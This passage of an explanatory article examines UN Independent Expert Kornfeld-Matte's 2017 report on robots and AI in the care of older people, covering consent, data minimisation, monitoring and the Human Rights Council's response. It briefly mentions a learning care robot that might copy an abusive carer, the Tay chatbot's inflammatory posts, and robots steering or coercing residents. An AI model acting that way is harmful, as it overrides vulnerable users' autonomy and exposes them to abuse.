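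The clearest acknowledgement of Kornfeld-Matte's work is in Mahler's 2020 report to the General Assembly. Mahler wrote that the work had laid an important basis for future experts and called the 2016 report "of particular importance". But Mahler wrongly attributed the list of five consequences to the 2016 report; it is in the 2014 and 2018 reports. In the same passage, Mahler credited the 2016 findings with giving the New York discussions new impetus. That claim comes from Kornfeld-Matte's own 2018 report, in an account of a conference Kornfeld-Matte had organised, so it is not independent evidence of influence.

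The order of events also makes it hard to trace the treaty process back to these reports. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called existing protection inadequate in 2012, and the Working Group found flaws in it in 2015, a year before the comprehensive report. EJIL: Talk! credits the Independent Expert's mandate with a substantial contribution but does not name Kornfeld-Matte. The Global Alliance for the Rights of Older People's *Debriefing for NGOs about the 58th session of the Human Rights Council* attributes the 2025 resolution to many years of campaigning by older people and civil society. When the July 2026 session opened, the chair thanked the five lead states, the UN human rights office, national institutions and civil society, but did not mention the Independent Experts.

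## What did the 2017 report say about robots and artificial intelligence in care?

On 21 July 2017 the United Nations published Kornfeld-Matte's report on robots and artificial intelligence in the care of older people, A/HRC/36/48. The 18-page report draws on treaties, the opinions of UN committees and academic research. It includes no device tests or user interviews. Kornfeld-Matte called the subject a "frontier issue" that urgently needed more study (para. 1).

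Assistive technology covers devices and systems that help a person do daily tasks, from walking aids to sensors and robots. Kornfeld-Matte saw three main uses for it in old age: monitoring a person's health and behaviour, helping the person or a carer with daily tasks, and providing company (para. 15). A care robot may do any of these. Care workers were scarce and populations were ageing, so she expected robots to do more of the work, with less supervision (paras. 13–14). She also predicted that algorithms would need only to outperform the average human for authority to shift to them, and she spent much of the report arguing against letting this happen.

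Existing law offered little guidance on assistive technology. Neither the two main human rights covenants nor the UN Principles for Older Persons specifically mention a right to it (para. 16). The Disability Convention obliges states to promote affordable devices, but it does not protect every older person (paras. 16–17). The Madrid Plan treats the technology mainly as a medical matter (para. 23), and none of these texts deals with its use in care homes (para. 24). The committee that monitors the Disability Convention had not specifically addressed whether anyone may impose a device on a person who needs support. Kornfeld-Matte thought that imposing one would violate the person's autonomy (para. 18).

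### The older person decides

Kornfeld-Matte applied the idea of autonomy from her 2015 report to machines. Older people must give specific consent before anyone introduces a device, and nobody else may consent for them (para. 29). They may refuse a robot, or accept one and later change their minds.

A right to refuse care from a robot means little if the only alternative is no care, and Kornfeld-Matte wrote that a person without "viable alternatives" has no real choice (para. 29). This may be the most expensive condition in the report, because a government that buys robots when it cannot find enough carers would still have to find carers for everyone who refuses a robot.

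Taking a device away also requires the user's consent, partly because people can become attached to robots that look or behave like humans (para. 33). Kornfeld-Matte did not discuss what should happen when a manufacturer stops supporting the device.

She also opposed delegating any decision with legal effects to an automated process (para. 37). A machine may answer questions and set out the options, much as a human supporter would, but she saw "a fine line" between suggesting an action and directing someone towards it (para. 35). If a carer tells a robot to give someone medicine and the person refuses, the robot must not force them to comply (para. 38). People also should not be penalised because a device has reported their behaviour to carers, doctors or insurers (para. 39).

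The European Union has since legislated against the worst kind of steering. In *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, a study of technology in social care, Crowther and McGregor (2022) quoted a ban in the draft AI Act on systems that exploit vulnerability due to age or disability. The draft covered systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept a ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age. That ban might apply to a companion robot that frightened someone with dementia into never going out. It probably wouldn't apply to a robot that nudged the same person towards mealtimes that suited the staff, although Kornfeld-Matte's standard would.

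### A fall sensor in the home

Suppose a woman with early dementia lives alone, and her daughter wants to install a fall sensor. Even with the diagnosis, the daughter can't consent for her. The mother may need help to decide, and someone must explain what the sensor records, who will see the data and how long they will keep it (paras. 30–31 and 51). She also needs another option, such as an alarm button or regular visits.

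If a mother agrees to a fall-detection system, she has agreed only to the detection of falls. Kornfeld-Matte asked whether such a system may also collect data about the user's habits (para. 32), and she later wrote that nobody may use data for a purpose the person did not originally accept (para. 53). By that rule, the system may alert the daughter after a fall, but it may keep a daily log of when her mother gets up or goes to the bathroom only if her mother has agreed to that too.

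The doctor might want several months of movement data to see how the dementia is progressing. Kornfeld-Matte required specific consent before anyone uses such data to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease (para. 62), so the doctor should presumably need it after the diagnosis too. The insurer has the weakest claim to the data. Even if the mother agreed to share it, the insurer could not charge her more for walking about at night, because that would penalise her for her own decisions (para. 39).

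The principle behind this is informational self-determination, a person's right to decide who may know, store and use facts about them. Kornfeld-Matte took it from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (para. 54). It includes a right to have records corrected and erased, which matters most if the mother decides to get rid of the sensor.

Similar products already existed. Mester (2017), in *Clustered ID with IE on the rights of older persons*, a statement for Israel at the Human Rights Council, praised a home monitor that learns a person's routine and alerts relatives to any deviation, giving the person's exact location. Mester presented this as a way to help people live independently. It may well do so, but this kind of reporting also worried Kornfeld-Matte. AGE Platform Europe's *Input for OHCHR annual thematic study* (2024) noted that it could shame users in front of their families or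 even reduce their insurance cover.

In principle the mother can opt out at any time, but she can't do so if she no longer remembers the sensor. Kornfeld-Matte asked for "particular safeguards" for people with severe cognitive difficulties (para. 31) but did not say what they should be. Her 2015 report suggests following the best interpretation of the mother's will and preferences. People might also consent in advance, while they still can, though Crowther and McGregor thought much more work was needed on how specific such instructions must be.

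The problem is still current. In July 2026 Zvezdan Pirtošek, a neurologist who had recently become Independent Expert, told the states drafting a treaty that support must never justify denying a person's will, preferences or legal agency (United Nations' *Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons (IGWG)* (2026), automatic transcript). The Council's September programme included his report on cognitive impairment and older people's rights (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). Pirtošek's principle would stop the daughter from simply taking over, but it doesn't settle whether she should leave the sensor on.

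### How much data is too much?

Under the principle of data minimisation, a device should collect no more data than its purpose requires. Kornfeld-Matte recognised that this is difficult for robots and artificial intelligence, which "by definition" need vast amounts of data (paras. 53 and 91). She still thought the principle could help to decide what data to store, for how long, and whether to anonymise it before sharing.

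A limit of "only what is necessary" is probably enough for a simple fall sensor, which can discard everything except the falls. It is less helpful for a robot that learns its user's routine, or learns from other robots through a remote server (paras. 36 and 50). Nobody knows in advance which data will prove useful to such a robot, so the limit may not exclude any.

The legal basis is also weaker than the report suggests. Kornfeld-Matte attributed the limits on the purpose and quantity of data collection to article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy but does not mention data. The limits therefore depend on how one interprets the article.

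Kornfeld-Matte discussed bias only briefly. Biased data can lead a system to discriminate, so she wanted someone to check the system's decisions against human rights standards (para. 61). She also objected to age limits on benefits that people can use to buy devices (para. 58). These limits can exclude older people before any algorithm is involved.

### Bracelets, abuse and care workers

The report presents GPS bracelets as both a source of freedom and a form of restraint. They let people with cognitive impairments go out alone (para. 26), and they can replace locked doors or sedation (para. 65). Most people would prefer a bracelet to a locked door, but the wearer is hardly freer than before if staff bring her back every time she reaches the gate.

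Kornfeld-Matte cited the disability committee's view that the right to liberty is absolute (para. 66), and wanted devices to help people exercise their rights (para. 67). Yet she later listed "wandering detection and prevention" and automatic door locks among the safety benefits of technology, and did not address who controls the locks (para. 85). Crowther and McGregor used automatic locks as an example of how technology could deprive people of their liberty in their own homes. The most useful test in the report is whether the wearer keeps control of the device and can have an alternative if it feels too restrictive (para. 68).

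Monitoring for abuse raises a similar problem. Kornfeld-Matte thought monitoring could deter and reveal abuse, but insisted that nobody should use it to monitor health workers, who have a right to privacy at work (para. 83). These aims conflict because a camera that records a carer hitting a resident also records the carer. A care home might allow access to recordings only when there are signs of harm, but the report does not propose this or any other compromise.

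Kornfeld-Matte found a milder case in New Zealand in 2020. Wearable devices there could track how much staff and residents talked, and prompt social contact when the word count fell too low (Kornfeld-Matte (2020), in *Visit to New Zealand*, para. 78). The devices were meant to reduce loneliness, but the same count could show a manager which staff rarely talk to residents. Her description did not mention the workers' privacy.

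She also thought that well-designed robots might reduce abuse by filling gaps left by untrained or overstretched carers (para. 82), but she cited no evidence for this. She warned that relying on robots could become neglect as carers withdraw, and that a machine that learns might copy an abusive carer (para. 84). Her only evidence for the copying was Tay, a chatbot that began posting inflammatory messages on Twitter in 2016.

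Both outcomes are possible, and much depends on how the time that machines save is used. Kornfeld-Matte hoped that staff would spend it with people (para. 14). In New Zealand, she reported a projection that artificial intelligence would save 20% of nurses' time and let doctors see more patients (para. 76). Seeing more patients may be a good thing, but it would not necessarily give each patient more time with a doctor.

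### Can a machine replace human contact?

Kornfeld-Matte wrote that "assistive technology cannot substitute for human care", but added that the right balance depends on the task and the person (para. 48). A robot that moves or feeds people without consulting them may violate their dignity (para. 41). But some people may prefer a machine to a human carer for washing and dressing (para. 55). In one European survey, most pensioners living in cities supported robots in care, while in another, 60% of EU citizens wanted to ban them. The two surveys covered different groups, so both results may be right.

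When the Council debated the report on 11 and 12 September 2017, Sierra Leone, Viet Nam and the United States all maintained that technology could not replace human care, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue* (2017). Kornfeld-Matte replied that the human hand would always be better, but that a labour shortage forces choices. She said robots could lift people and deliver food and medicine, leaving people to provide affection. This division is too simple, because lifting and feeding someone also involve human contact. Her own report had warned that robots doing such tasks might leave older people with less of it (para. 73).

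In 2026 robots are still some way from doing the heavy part of this work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), described a laboratory demonstration in which AIREC, a humanoid care robot from Waseda University in Japan and its partners, lifted a dummy from a bed into a wheelchair without human help. The dummy weighed 15 kg, and its wrists and knees were loosely fastened to make the task easier. The robot's shoulders are too weak to lift a person of about 50 kg or more. AIREC also repeats a movement learned in simulation without correcting it along the way, so it could not respond by itself to a patient who changed their mind halfway. This is a serious limitation if consent has to last throughout the lift.

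Companion robots have come further, at least in everyday use. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes robots that recite poems, play chess and lead tai chi at a nursing home in Shenzhen. One had arrived only that morning, so the article is better evidence of what the robots can do than of whether residents benefit over time. In October 2026, a Texas medical university was still recruiting older people to try ElliQ, a companion robot that gives reminders and asks how they are (UTMB, 2026). Kornfeld-Matte asked in 2017 for a thorough assessment of how far such robots can make up for missing human company (para. 89), which neither source provides.

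Reports from people's homes are more encouraging, but only in individual cases. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one couple for whom a robot made a difference, but calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream". Older people and their carers may also want different things from a robot. In The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), older people wanted help preventing falls, while carers wanted help moving the people they care for, so a buyer who asks only carers could easily choose a robot that doesn't meet older people's needs.

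### What did Kornfeld-Matte recommend?

Her recommendations ask for more study and consultation than regulation:

- **Impact assessments:** States and others should assess how assistive technology and robots affect human rights, using guidelines still to be written (para. 95).
- **Audits:** Checking algorithms and machine decisions is "essential in avoiding discriminatory treatment" (para. 95). The report does not say who should do it.
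- **Participation:** Older people should help to design and develop the technology, and take part in public decisions about introducing it (para. 97).
- **Precaution:** Robotics researchers should follow the precautionary principle and anticipate possible effects, "while encouraging progress" (para. 97). This is not a call to stop the research.
- **Access:** States should include assistive technology in health and social protection schemes and keep traditional care available (para. 93). Advanced robots must not distract from making basic devices available to everyone (para. 92).

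Kornfeld-Matte asked states to explore ways of monitoring the technology, including through "discussions about the establishment of a dedicated watchdog on artificial intelligence" (para. 100). AGE Platform Europe reported that she "suggests the establishment" of such a watchdog, but she had asked only for discussions about one. She did not say whether it should be national or international, or what powers it should have.

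### The response

Before the Council met, Barret Bertelloni and Brown (2017), writing for the digital rights groups APC and Access Now, listed the report among the session's reports on internet-related rights. Most states that discussed the report in the Council welcomed it, often with a reservation. The African Group warned that new technologies could create a new form of dependency, and Qatar warned that they could alienate older people from their families. Austria asked how to reconcile the technologies with privacy.

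*Statement by Mr. Kansuke Nagaoka* (2017) gave the Council a practical example from Japan, where long-term care insurance had covered assistive technology since 2000 for people with a certain level of need, and the state had supported companies developing care robots since 2012. The UK government's statement, *Human Rights Council 36* (2017), came closest to Kornfeld-Matte's concerns. It warned of biased datasets, accepted a right to refuse particular forms of support, and called for older people to be involved in design.

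Australia raised the main objection. It agreed that access to assistive technology could help people with disabilities, including some older people, but denied that international law contains a "right to assistive technology" or a "right to assisted living in old age". It argued that proposing new rights drew attention away from failures to apply existing ones. Kornfeld-Matte had herself found no specific mention of a right to assistive technology in the main treaties, and had asked only to "explore further" what a right to assisted living might contain (para. 99). She and Australia therefore disagreed mainly about whether to add new rights to the law.

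In her closing remarks on the second day, she called the need for a binding instrument obvious, according to UN Geneva. Her report does not recommend a treaty.

AGE Platform Europe welcomed the report, particularly its criticism of age limits, but noted that many older people still lacked hearing aids or wheelchairs. *Artificial intelligence and ageing*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes how the benefits of AI are also distributed unequally by age, gender and region.

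In December 2018 Kornfeld-Matte and Khaled Hassine, a legal officer at the UN human rights office, presented the argument to a wider audience in *Two Revolutions*, an article in the UN's magazine, the UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2018). The article repeated much of the report's wording. They still wanted to explore ways of holding the technology to account, but left out the watchdog.

Kornfeld-Matte's 2020 report on New Zealand was more specific. She found fall sensors in some retirement villages and interactive robots in some dementia units (para. 78). A national assessment system held so much information about older people's health and behaviour that she thought the "glass human being", a person with no secrets left, was becoming real (para. 82). Its software also let families, advocates and payers follow a person's progress. She asked the government to regulate the collection and use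 of data, and to develop the capacity to check that new devices are safe and effective (para. 115). She also recommended a human rights impact assessment of care robots involving a representative sample of older people, including the very old (para. 116). In 2017 she had not named older people among those to consult on the guidelines for such assessments, though she may have included them under "civil society".

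The UN human rights office's *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices* (2025) cites the 2017 report on robotic support. It shares Kornfeld-Matte's concerns about privacy and biased data, and finds that human support "remains crucial" (para. 90). But it also lists a reduced need for in-person support among the benefits of assistive technology, because people can then manage their time better (para. 85). That is probably true for a disabled person with a busy life, but for someone whose carer is the only visitor that day, it means the loss of contact that Kornfeld-Matte had warned about.
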